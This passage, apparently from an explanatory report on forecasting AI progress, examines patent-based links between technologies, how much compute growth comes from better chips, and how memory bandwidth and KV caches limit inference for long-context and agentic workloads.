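g₂ = 0.5 × 5% + 0.25 × (g₁ + g₂)

Adding the two lines gives g₁ + g₂ = 7%, so the last term is 1.75% for both. The first technology grows at 2.75% and the second at 4.25%. If research growth in the first doubles to 4%, the sum rises to 9%, and the growth rates become 4.25% and 4.75%.

| | No links, before | No links, after | Linked, before | Linked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
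| Technology 1 | 2% | 4% | 2.75% | 4.25% |
| Technology 2 | 5% | 5% | 4.25% | 4.75% |

The second technology gains half a percentage point without any extra research of its own. If the first were chips and the second AI, doubling the growth of chip research would make AI knowledge grow about 12% faster. These numbers are invented. Using real patent data, Pichler and colleagues estimated β at 0.85 to 0.94. That suggests much stronger links, but β also includes a field's reliance on its own earlier work.

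They fitted the model to data from 1947 to 2002 and forecast the number of patents in each field for every year from 2003 to 2017. For comparison, they used a standard statistical method that extends each field's own past trend. They measured error as a percentage of the true number of patents. When they gave the model the actual future growth of the linked fields, its error was on average 28 percentage points lower than the standard method's. With no information about the future, its error was 20 points lower (for example, 40% instead of 60%).

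A forecaster in 2002 could have achieved only the second figure. To get the larger gain for AI, she would have needed to know how fast chips, memory and networks were going to advance. The 20% is also an average of very different results. The model did better than the standard method in 63% of fields and significantly worse in 18%.

The 20% gain may also be weaker evidence than it seems that upstream advances predict downstream ones. Without information about the future, the model combines long-run averages for the linked fields and makes little use of their latest growth. A sudden advance in chips in 2001 would hardly have changed the forecast for any field that uses them. Some of the gain could therefore come from steadier estimates.

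### Common causes and feedback

Linked fields can also grow together because the same event, such as a wave of investment in computing, affects both. *A new mapping of technological interdependence* (Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini, 2023) points out that researchers who do not account for such events can mistake their effects for the spread of knowledge.

The researchers studied 6.5 million US patents from 1976 to 2021 in 128 sectors, and subtracted each year's average to remove the effects of events that affected all sectors equally. They measured the links in two ways, by citations and by how similar the wording of patent summaries was. Similar wording can reveal a connection between two inventions even if neither patent cites the other.

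Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues found that a sector's own history predicted its patenting far better than innovation in linked sectors did. Before they accounted for that history, a 1% rise in innovation in linked sectors went with a rise in the sector's own innovation of 0.11% by the citation measure and 0.54% by the wording measure. After they accounted for each sector's stock of past patents, its inventors and its number of patent applicants, the effects shrank to 0.009% and 0.12%. This correction may go too far, because an upstream advance from ten years ago would already have added to the sector's stock of patents and so would count as its own history. The true effect probably lies between the two sets of numbers.

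The strength of the links also seems to change over time. Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues tested whether each sector responded after the year in which innovation in its neighbors rose most sharply. They found no consistent response over the whole period, but from 1995 onward sectors did respond, within about five years, and the effect then faded. Pichler and colleagues found that growth in linked fields became more closely correlated over time. These findings are mildly encouraging for AI forecasts, since the recent period is the relevant one, but they also mean that a relationship estimated in one period may not hold in the next.

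Influence can also run in both directions. *Technology networks* (Napolitano, Evangelou and colleagues, 2018) identified groups of fields that feed each other in loops. At the start of the data, fields in these groups averaged about twice as many patent applications as other fields, and by 2011 about ten times as many. This does not prove that the loops caused the growth, because fields with many patent applications may be more likely to join a loop. AI and chips plausibly form such a loop, in which case a correlation between them would partly reflect AI's effect on chips.

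### From patents to capabilities

Even a perfect forecast of AI patents would not predict what AI systems can do. A patent count gives a minor adjustment and a major invention equal weight unless researchers weight the patents, usually by citations. Citations are also flawed. Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues note that some applicants leave out relevant earlier work for strategic reasons, and that outcomes depend on which examiner handles the application. Researchers first described AlexNet and the transformer in conference papers, and AI companies keep many of their methods secret. Researchers have no established way to convert a 10% increase in patents into a gain in benchmark scores.

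Breakthroughs are even harder to predict. Acemoglu and colleagues studied what they call regular innovation and leave open whether large leaps follow the same pattern. Pichler and colleagues used a fixed list of fields and acknowledge that this ignores the emergence of breakthrough technologies. A new kind of technology has no past growth rate or citation record, so their method could not have included it in a forecast until it was established.

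The best evidence that patents can predict direction comes from *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (Fenoaltea, Santoro and colleagues, 2026), which used a different method to try to predict which technologies inventors would combine for the first time. The researchers trained a language model to treat the patent office's technology codes as words, and measured how similar the language around any two codes was. Before two technologies first appeared together in a patent, their descriptions had usually been growing more alike. Almost twenty years before that first patent, such pairs were already more similar, on average, than random pairs.

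Fenoaltea and colleagues used patents from 2006 to 2010 to score pairs of technologies that no patent had yet combined. They then checked which pairs appeared together unusually often in later patents. A randomly chosen pair that did had a higher score than a randomly chosen pair that did not about 94% of the time.

That is much better than guessing, but successes were extremely rare, at about one pair in 20,000. Even if the top 1% of pairs contained every success, a forecaster who kept only those pairs would still have about 200 candidates for each success. The scores also do not predict what a combination will be able to do. In principle, such a method might have shown graphics chips and neural networks drawing closer before 2012, but it would not have predicted the large jump in image recognition that resulted. The scores are based on how inventors write rather than on how fast the upstream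 technology is improving, so they offer little support for predicting direction from hardware trends.

### Why interdependent parts slow improvement

A technology's design may affect how quickly it benefits from better parts, but patent studies treat each technology as a single unit. Arthur and Polak's simulation does not address this effect because it does not consider improvement in performance, as *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues model that improvement in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009).

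In their model, a technology consists of many components, each with a cost. Engineers pick a component at random and try a new version, which also changes the costs of the components that depend on it. They keep the new version only if the combined cost of the component and those that depend on it falls.

Suppose that new costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that every component currently costs 0.1. If changing a component affects only its own cost, a random new version is cheaper 10% of the time. If the change alters the costs of three components at once, the three new costs must add up to less than 0.3 for the total to fall. That happens only 0.45% of the time (0.3³ ÷ 6), so each attempt is about 22 times less likely to be an improvement.

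After many attempts, McNerney and colleagues show, costs fall along a power law:

cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(γd))

Here d is the number of components that each change affects, and γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. When γ is 1, halving the cost takes twice as many attempts if d is 1, but eight times as many if d is 3. When γd is 3, each doubling of attempts lowers the cost by about 20%, which is typical of the cost trends that forecasters extrapolate. The total number of components does not affect the long-run rate, so a machine with a thousand independent parts could eventually improve faster than one with ten parts that all depend on each other.

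In most real designs, some components have more connections than others. The components that are hardest to improve make up a growing share of the total cost and become the bottleneck. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg had earlier argued that such bottlenecks guide where inventors direct their efforts. If there is only one bottleneck component, the model produces long periods of little change followed by sudden drops in cost. An AI system could therefore improve unevenly even if most of its parts improve steadily.

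McNerney and colleagues proposed comparing engineers' diagrams of real designs with each technology's cost history, but did not do so. The difficulty of improving a component, γ, is also hard to measure separately. Their model assumes blind trial and error and a design whose connections never change, but engineers learn from earlier attempts and often redesign a product so that its parts depend less on each other. CUDA may be an example of this in AI, because it let Nvidia redesign its chips while much of the software running on them stayed the same.

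## Chips: how much growth in computing power comes from better hardware

Chips have published speeds and prices, so their progress is easier to measure than progress recorded in patents. We can use those figures to estimate how much of the growth in AI's computing power came from better chips, and how much came from buying more chips and running them for longer. Better chips account for roughly a quarter of the growth in the largest training runs, although this share depends on the period and on how we measure improvement.

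### How chips got faster

Chips compute with microscopic switches called transistors. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the rate to every two years, and the trend became known as Moore's law. It describes what manufacturers achieved and paid for, and no law of physics guarantees it.

For decades, smaller transistors were also faster. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974, starting from the power that a transistor uses:

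power ∝ capacitance × voltage² × switching frequency

Under Dennard scaling, shrinking every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its former size also reduced its capacitance, the charge it holds per volt, to 0.7. Engineers could then lower the voltage to 0.7 of its former value and raise the frequency by a factor of 1.43. Each transistor used about half as much power (0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43 = 0.49) and took up half the area, so a chip of the same size could hold twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times faster, without getting hotter.

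Dennard scaling, in which engineers reduced the voltage each time they shrank transistors, ended in 2004 or 2005, according to *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021). Transistors leak current even when they are off, and the leakage gets much worse at low voltages, so engineers could no longer reduce the voltage with each shrink. If the voltage stays the same, a smaller, faster transistor uses as much power as the old one in half the area, so the chip produces twice as much heat per square millimeter. To limit the heat, manufacturers mostly stopped raising frequencies.

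This hurt CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, which are designed to run varied instructions quickly, one after another. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that CPUs improved by 48% a year at the peak of Moore's law but only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. Over a decade, a processor becomes 50 times better at the first rate and only about twice as good at the second.

GPUs could make better use of the extra transistors. A typical GPU runs at about a third of a CPU's frequency but does around 100 times as many calculations in each cycle. It is faster only for suitable work, and Thompson and Spanuth list four features that help: many calculations can run at once, they follow a regular pattern, each needs little data from memory, and few digits of precision are needed. Neural networks mostly fit this description, and Nvidia estimated in 2017 that AlexNet ran at least 35 times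 faster on a GPU. Databases fit it badly and still run mainly on CPUs.

Designers then adapted the chips further to neural networks. Google's TPU (2015) and Nvidia's V100 (2017) have matrix units, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers with one instruction. A chip uses about twenty times as much energy to read and decode an ordinary multiply-and-add instruction as to do the arithmetic. A matrix instruction triggers so much more arithmetic that reading and decoding it takes only about a fifth as much energy as the arithmetic.

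Chips also switched to shorter numbers. A 32-bit number can take about 4 billion values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number 16. Shorter formats need less storage and smaller circuits, and neural networks work fairly well despite the rounding. Epoch AI gives a rough rule that halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed.

Nvidia's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), a keynote at Hot Chips, divides up a thousandfold gain in peak speed between the K20X of 2012 and the H100 of 2022:

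| Source of the gain | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 40% |
| Matrix units and other complex instructions | 12.5 | 37% |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5 | 13% |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 10% |

The thousandfold figure overstates the improvement because it counts a 32-bit operation in 2012 and an 8-bit operation in 2022 as equal. The table's last row also applies only if half of a model's weights are zeros arranged in a pattern the chip can skip. The table probably understates the contribution of smaller transistors, too. The K20X had about 7 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion, and without the additional transistors Nvidia would have had less room for matrix units.

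### Gains that run out

Most of these gains are hard to repeat. AI chips have already gone from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit or 4-bit ones, and 4 bits can be halved only twice before reaching a single bit. Epoch AI judges that developers had captured most of the easy gains from shorter formats by 2025. Improving matrix units further would also gain little, because removing all their remaining overhead would save only about a sixth of the energy. Skipping more zeros would help only if models still worked well with most of their weights set to zero.

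Shrinking transistors is the only improvement in the table that manufacturers have been able to repeat for half a century, but each step costs more. Thompson and Spanuth report that the cost of a leading-edge chip factory rose 11% a year for 25 years, while the number of companies that had one fell from 25 in 2002–2003 to four by 2014–2016. But predictions that miniaturization is about to stall have a poor record. Thompson and Spanuth cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that manufacturers would be producing 5-nanometer chips at scale by 2026, but Nvidia's H100 was already using that generation of technology in 2022.

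The easy gains were disappearing by the time Nvidia designed its next flagship, the B200. Its peak speed was five times the H100's, but better transistors contributed a factor of only about 1.2. Using 4-bit numbers contributed a factor of two, and joining two large pieces of silicon in one package contributed another two. Chipmakers can keep adding silicon for some time, but this also raises the cost.

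Nvidia's blog post *Heeding Huang's Law*, named after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that each new processor needs fresh inventions, whereas engineers a generation ago could rely on the physics of smaller transistors. If so, extending the thousandfold trend into the future assumes inventions that nobody has made yet. That assumption may prove correct, but Huang's law lacks the kind of physical reason that Dennard scaling gave for expecting the next improvement.

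### Dividing up the growth in compute

Epoch AI published these growth rates in November 2026:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models | 5× | Since 2020 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | Since 2024 |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | Since 2023 |
| Training cost | 3.5× | Not specified |

If a company's budget stayed the same, better price-performance would let it use 1.49 times as much compute each year. The rest of the fivefold growth has to come from spending more, which includes the cost of keeping chips busy for longer:

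5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 3.4

This is close to the 3.5-fold growth in training cost. The match is weaker confirmation than it looks, because researchers usually estimate both cost and compute from the same information about chips and training time.

To say what share of the growth came from better price-performance, we need logarithms, because the two factors multiply. If chips become twice as good and spending also doubles, compute rises fourfold, and each factor should get half the credit. Here the calculation is:

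log 1.49 ÷ log 5 ≈ 0.25

So better price-performance supplies about a quarter of the growth, and higher spending and longer runs supply the rest.

The estimates cover different periods, however. Epoch AI's older estimate is that performance per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or grown 1.32-fold a year. If that rate is closer to the truth for 2020 to 2022, the share for the whole period since 2020 would be between 17% and 25%. The estimates are also statistically uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% ranges for annual growth are 1.36- to 1.66-fold for price-performance and 4- to 6-fold for training compute. Combining the extremes gives a share between 17% and 37%.

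Number formats also complicate the calculation. Epoch AI's measure of price-performance multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long scores the same. Estimates of training compute usually count every operation equally, whatever its length in bits. Suppose developers of leading models moved from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic over three years, which doubled their speed. That would multiply the hardware gain by a further 1.26 a year and raise the hardware share from 25% to 39%. Spending would then need to grow only 2.7-fold a year, which fits the cost figure less well, so the largest training runs probably haven't gained the full doubling in speed.

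Several other comparisons give similar answers:

| What grew | Period | Growth per year | Part due to better hardware | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading models | Since 2018 | 4.2× | 1.41× per chip | 24% |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 2.5× | 1.3× per dollar | 31% |
| OpenAI's computing power | 2024–2025 | 4× | 1.3× per watt | 21% |
| All AI chips sold | Early 2023 to late 2025 | 3.8× | 1.4× per dollar | 25% |

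The first row comes from Epoch AI's decomposition, in which the number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year and training time 1.53-fold. The three factors multiply to somewhat less than 4.2 because some figures are missing for some models. The 24% slightly overstates hardware's contribution, since faster chips also cost more. For the second row, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that performance doubled every nine months while hardware cost rose 1.9-fold a year. That dataset covers over 500 systems but perhaps only 10–20% of those in existence. For the third row, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled its power capacity in both years while its computing power grew about fourfold. The last row uses Epoch AI's quarterly sales figures, which put spending on AI chips at $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. These checks are not fully independent,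 because Epoch AI supplied most of the data.

The one-quarter share also varies with the period measured. If we start the last row a year later, in early 2024, spending rises 2.7-fold and performance per dollar rises 2.5-fold, so better hardware supplies nearly half of the growth. Buyers had just switched to a new generation of chips, and the rapid growth in spending of 2023 was over.

Longer training is another source of growth that cannot continue forever. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a company that started later would have better chips and methods. It estimates that leading developers will reach this limit around 2027.

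### Why chip trends give poor forecasts on their own

Training compute at the frontier has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At five times a year, that growth takes 5.7 years. Over the same period, performance per dollar growing at 1.49 times a year would rise only tenfold, so 10,000-fold growth on a fixed budget would take 23 years. A forecaster in 2020 who predicted chip improvements exactly but assumed constant budgets would have underestimated the growth in training compute by a factor of a thousand.

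Predicting compute would also have required predicting investment, and chip trends would have been little help with that. After ChatGPT's release, quarterly spending on AI chips rose from $3.8 billion in early 2023 to $27 billion in the second quarter of 2024. Falling prices can't have caused that increase, because performance per dollar improved at only about 6% a year.

Giving hardware only a quarter of the credit may understate its effect, because cheaper computing can lead people to spend more in total. If a $1 billion training run had cost $10 billion on older chips, perhaps nobody would have paid for it, yet the decomposition counts the whole $1 billion as investment. The quarter therefore measures only hardware's direct contribution. We can't tell from these figures how much of the spending would have happened without the earlier improvements in chips.

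Even price-performance is hard to extrapolate, because it rises in jumps. After the slow period, it roughly doubled each year from mid-2024 as buyers moved from the H100 to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. One Blackwell chip, the GB300, offers 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar. Extrapolating from the first 18 months would have led forecasters to expect almost no progress, or far too much from the next 18 if the long-run rate holds. Growth in computing capacity may have slowed again by late 2026, but Epoch AI warns that this could be a pause between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its next generation, Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July.

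Prices depend on competition as well as engineering. Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times the GB300's performance per dollar in Epoch AI's data, but part of the gap arises because the data compare what Google pays for its chips with what Nvidia charges for its own, which includes a large profit. If competitors forced Nvidia to accept a smaller profit, price-performance would jump without any advance in technology. All these figures use peak speeds, which chips rarely reach, partly because memory has not kept up with processors.

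### Do specialized chips fragment computing?

Thompson and Spanuth raise a different problem with using general computing trends to predict AI. They argue that CPUs improved quickly partly because almost everybody used them. Sales to offices, households and laboratories paid for better CPUs, which attracted more buyers. When CPU improvement slowed, users whose work suited specialized chips had a reason to switch to them. Their switching leaves less money for improving CPUs, which gives more users a reason to switch. Thompson and Spanuth expect computing to split into a fast lane of applications with their own chips and a slow lane of applications that have to stay on CPUs.

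The crucial part of their argument is how long a specialized chip keeps its advantage. Suppose it is twice as fast as a CPU. If CPUs improve 48% a year, they catch up in less than two years, but at 8% a year it takes nine. A longer advantage is worth more to the buyer, so the maker can recover its fixed costs, about $80 million for a leading-edge chip in 2018, from fewer sales. Thompson and Spanuth calculated how many chips it would have to make:

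| Speed advantage over a CPU | If CPUs improve 48% a year | If CPUs improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | About 1,000,000 chips | 81,000 chips |
| 100× | 83,000 chips | 15,000 chips |

AI easily passes this test. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e shipped about 40,000 units in its first quarter and 173,000 in its second. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts shipments of all TPUs at roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. Leading-edge chips cost more to design now than in 2018, but even if the 81,000 threshold were ten times higher, that quarter's TPU shipments would almost reach it.

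AI also seems to be one of the fields where chips are still improving quickly. The performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023, almost exactly the rate that Thompson and Spanuth give for CPUs in their best years, though the measures differ, so the match is a coincidence. There is less sign of fragmentation within AI. Google, Amazon and Huawei design their own chips, but Nvidia still supplied about two-thirds of the AI computing capacity in use by late 2025, so much of the field shares a common platform.

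Their economic forecast has held up less well. From 1996 to 2016, the chip market grew 5% a year, while the cost of new factories and manufacturing processes rose 13% a year. Thompson and Spanuth calculated that on those trends the industry could support only one leading-edge manufacturer by some time between 2026 and 2032, and concluded that within about ten years manufacturers would have to introduce new generations of chip technology much more slowly. They did not anticipate how much AI companies would spend. Buyers spent $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of $240 billion a year. By comparison, the entire semiconductor industry took in $343 billion in 2016, before adjusting for inflation. Much of the $240 billion is profit for Nvidia and does not pay for manufacturing, but AI chips are still a large new source of demand for leading-edge manufacturing.

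The cycle that once drove CPU progress appears to have started again with AI chips, with AI companies as the main customers. AI chips are therefore more useful to forecasters than computers in general, but their progress probably depends partly on AI's commercial success. If investors lost interest in AI, spending on chips would fall first, and chips would probably improve more slowly after a few years.

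## Memory: why moving data limits long-context and agentic AI

A chip reaches its peak speed only when data arrives as fast as the chip can process it. While a language model writes an answer, the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Growth in peak speed is therefore a poor guide to how many people or AI agents the world's chips can serve.

### The memory wall

Arithmetic speed tends to grow faster than memory bandwidth, a tendency engineers call the memory wall. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, which covers chips from before Nvidia's Blackwell generation, found that arithmetic speed doubled about every 2.3 years and bandwidth only every 4.1 years. At those rates, a chip's arithmetic becomes about 20 times faster in ten years, but its bandwidth only 5.4 times greater. The chip can then do nearly four times as many operations for each byte it fetches,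 but a program that needs only a few operations per byte can't use the extra arithmetic speed.

This is partly because arithmetic circuits fill the area of a chip, while most data has to enter along the edges, where there is less room. Faster memory also takes up more space. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, explains that SRAM is extremely fast but holds little for its size, while ordinary DRAM is dense and cheap but lacks bandwidth. AI chips mostly use a compromise called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of DRAM chips placed beside the processor. HBM is the most expensive part of an AI chip, according to Epoch AI, and was perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025.

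### Why writing an answer is slower than reading a prompt

A simple rule, known as the roofline model, estimates how long a task takes:

running time = the larger of (arithmetic time, data-movement time)

The rule uses the larger time instead of the sum because a chip can do both jobs at once, for example by fetching the weights of one layer while it calculates with those of the layer before. (The name comes from a graph of speed against operations per byte, which slopes upward and then goes flat, like a roof.)

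According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, Nvidia's B200 can do 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second and read 8 trillion bytes a second from memory. It therefore needs to do about 1,100 operations per byte to stay busy. A 4-bit weight takes up half a byte and needs two operations per token, which is four operations per byte. If the chip fetches each weight to process a single token, its arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time. To keep them busy, the chip has to process about 280 tokens each time it reads the weights.

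When a model reads a prompt, a stage called prefill, all the tokens are already there, so the chip can process them together and use one reading of the weights for many tokens. Arithmetic usually limits the speed of this stage, as it does in training. When the model writes, a stage called decoding, each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to reread the weights every time. Memory bandwidth usually limits this stage. The main remedy is to serve many users at once, so that one reading of the weights produces a token for each of them.

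However, users cannot share a KV cache, because each conversation has its own, which the chip rereads for each new token. The cache stores the key and value that each layer of a transformer computes for every token. The key is used to calculate how relevant the token is to later tokens, and the value holds the information passed on to them. Storing both saves the chip from recalculating them for each new token.

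### A trillion weights on 72 chips

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) applies the roofline rule to Kimi K2.6, an openly available model with about a trillion weights. The model runs on a GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips. Each second, the rack can do 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations and move 576 terabytes of data. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. B is the number of users the rack serves at once.

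| Stage | Arithmetic | Data movement |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 8,000 tokens | 1B ms | 0.9 + 0.0005B ms |
| Writing 1,000 tokens | 0.5B ms | 868 + 0.5B ms |
| Total | 1.5B ms | 869 + 0.5B ms |

We can check most of these entries. Kimi uses only 32 billion of its weights for any one token, so reading an 8,000-token prompt takes 2 × 32 billion × 8,000, or 512 trillion, operations. The rack does that in 0.71 ms, and attention to earlier tokens brings the time to about 1 ms per user. Different tokens use different weights, so with many users the rack has to fetch nearly all the weights. At half a byte each, the weights fill 500 gigabytes, which takes 0.87 ms to move. The rack moves them once for the prompts but 1,000 times for the answers, which accounts for the 868 ms. Each user's cache is about 280 megabytes, and reading it 1,000 times adds roughly 0.5 ms per user.

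The arithmetic for writing the answer is less clear because the article gives conflicting figures. It first gives 0.3B ms for each decoding step, which would total 300B ms for the whole answer, but then uses 0.5B ms for the whole answer. The 0.3B ms is probably also meant as a total. If it is the more accurate figure, the rack's maximum output is about 15% higher than the numbers below.

The two stages use different parts of the chip, so the rack can do the calculations for one batch's prompts while it fetches data for another batch's answers. The time per batch is then the larger of 1.5B ms and 869 + 0.5B ms. With 100 users (B = 100), a batch takes 919 ms and the rack produces 100 × 1,000 tokens, or about 109,000 tokens a second.

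| Users at once | Time per batch | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 870 ms | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 919 ms | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 869 | 1,304 ms | 667,000 | 767 |
| 2,000 | 3,000 ms | 667,000 | 333 |

Up to 869 users, each new user adds little time, because the rack spends most of its time fetching weights that it needs however many users there are. Beyond that, arithmetic takes longer than fetching the weights, so adding users slows the answers without increasing total output. If the stages did not overlap, 869 users would get about 400,000 tokens a second in total.

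These figures assume an ideal rack with none of the losses of real systems, and they leave out speculative decoding, a shortcut described below. Epoch AI estimated the losses from 111 test runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5 in InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public collection of speed measurements. In the best fit, the hardware reached 65% of peak arithmetic speed and 30% of peak bandwidth, with an extra delay of 5 ms per token. Epoch AI's full model, which includes speculative decoding, gave 610,000 or 640,000 tokens a second (the article gives both) before these losses and 400,000 after them.

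The model fits the measured speeds only roughly. Before the correction, it overestimated them fivefold on average, though by less in the fastest runs. The 30% also includes time that chips spend sending data to each other, so the figure for memory alone may be higher.

### Long contexts and agents

Epoch AI then estimated how many tokens the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could write each second if all of them ran Kimi K2.6:

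| Prompt length | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

A prompt 16 times longer cuts output 40-fold. Most of the drop comes from the extra tokens to process. Each output token now comes with 128 prompt tokens instead of eight, which makes the total, including the output, about 14 times as large. The rest comes from attention, which compares each token with more earlier tokens.

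The extra work in this calculation is mostly arithmetic. When a model reads a prompt from scratch, the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the prompt's length, while the cache grows in proportion to the length. At 25,000 tokens, arithmetic becomes the limit at 130 users instead of 869. Yet the same article describes long software engineering requests as more deeply limited by memory. Both can be true because the limit depends on whether the rack has to read the prompt again.

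An agent's later requests often repeat much of the earlier conversation, as SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference* explains. If the provider has kept the cache from earlier requests, the model needs to process only the new text.

Suppose an agent with 262,000 tokens of context generates a 1,000-token answer on the same rack. At about 35 kilobytes per token, its cache is 9.2 gigabytes, and reading it 1,000 times, once per output token, takes 16 ms of the rack's bandwidth. Processing the whole context from scratch would take more than 200 ms of arithmetic, so arithmetic would be the limit. If the context is already cached and there are only 1,000 new input tokens, the arithmetic takes less than 10 ms, so bandwidth is the limit. Adding users does not change this, because each has a separate cache.

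Caches also need space. The GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of memory, which, after storing the weights, leaves room for the caches of about 1,400 such agents, including those waiting for a tool to finish. Providers can move idle caches to ordinary memory or solid-state drives, and send each request to the machine that already holds its cache. Both methods are now central to serving agents, as SemiAnalysis describes, and both depend on fast links between machines.

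### How designers reduce the traffic

One way to reduce the traffic is to shrink the cache. Kimi K2.6 does this with multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Ordinary attention has many parallel "heads", each with its own keys and values. Kimi has 64 heads, so with ordinary attention and 128 numbers per key and per value, it would store 16,384 numbers for each token in each layer. Latent attention instead stores one compressed list of about 576 numbers, from which the model can reconstruct the keys and values for all the heads.

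Reconstructing them for every new token would be slow. Engineers avoid this by merging the reconstruction step into the model's other weights in advance, so that the chip can calculate directly with the compressed lists. These are longer than a single head's keys, and attention during decoding takes three to four times as much arithmetic as before. That is usually a good trade, because the arithmetic circuits would otherwise be waiting. With ordinary attention, the cache in the worked example would be 28 times larger, and the rack would produce fewer than 70,000 tokens a second for 869 users instead of 667,000. (Many other models already let groups of heads share keys and values, so the gain over those is smaller.)

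Speculative decoding produces more tokens each time the weights are read. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, much as it would read a prompt. It keeps the guesses that match its own predictions and discards the rest. Epoch AI estimates that the best versions triple decoding speed at a given number of users, and multiply total output by 1.6 to 2 once the time for reading prompts is included. The method helps only when memory bandwidth is the limit. On the example rack, it would be useful with 100 users, but with 869 it would mainly waste arithmetic on wrong guesses.

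Providers can also use separate hardware for reading and writing, running prefill on one group of chips and sending the finished caches to another group for decoding. By February 2026, these split systems were common enough that *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) included them in SemiAnalysis's benchmark. Nvidia also designed a chip for prefill, the Rubin CPX, with cheaper memory instead of HBM.

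Specialized chips are risky because the work may change. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that agents differ widely in how much arithmetic they need for each byte they move or store. An agent that operates a computer may need a very different balance of computing power and memory from a chatbot. A company that bought many prefill chips for users who paste in long documents would have too many if its workload shifted to agents with stored caches.

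### Measuring the capacity to run agents

Peak speed doesn't reflect most of this, so on 9 November 2026 Epoch AI published the Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. In the test load, each request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026).

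By this measure, one GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200 from the previous generation. Its memory is only twice as large and its memory bandwidth is only 1.7 times higher, so neither difference alone explains the result.

Storing fewer copies of the model accounts for some of the difference. H200s usually come in servers of eight, with 1,128 gigabytes of memory. If each server holds its own copy of Kimi K2.6, the weights take up nearly half of that, leaving room for about 68 caches of 9.2 gigabytes, or fewer than nine per chip. In a rack of 72 GB300s, one copy of the weights takes up 2% of the memory, leaving room for about 31 caches per chip. Each GB300 therefore has about twice the memory of an H200 but can hold the caches of 3.6 times as many agents. The remaining gain presumably comes from faster links and support for shorter number formats, which the Index also counts.

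*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 18 November) combined the Index with chip sales figures. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the total capacity of all AI chips sold to date to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while their total peak 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. iXBT gives a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 for the growth in agent capacity. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of agent capacity but half of peak arithmetic.

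The range covers uncertainty about how many chips of each kind companies shipped, but not the choice of test load, which matters more. An agent with 262,000 tokens of context is an extreme case. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, has a benchmark based on recorded coding agents, and its requests average about 27,000 tokens, according to Nvidia. At that length the caches are a tenth of the size, so memory should matter less and capacity would probably grow at a rate closer to that of arithmetic.

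The Index also estimates what hardware could do, without allowing for immature software. In a check with the model Kimi K3, GB300s reached about half the calculated output. If the Index overrated every chip by the same factor, the growth rate would not change. But if it overrated only Blackwell chips, all by a factor of two, growth could have been as low as 2.9-fold.

Some measurements show a much larger advantage for newer chips. Artificial Analysis counted how many coding agents a system can serve at acceptable speeds, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200. That ratio of 41 is five times what the Index gives. The benchmark used a very large model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which probably left H200 servers with little memory for caches. The advantage of newer chips therefore depends heavily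 on the model and the workload.

### Why the May forecast was lower

In a May article, Epoch AI had expected the world's inference capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year. It based this on total computing power growing 3.4-fold a year and total memory bandwidth growing 4.1-fold, and argued that the slower of the two would limit capacity growth in the long run.

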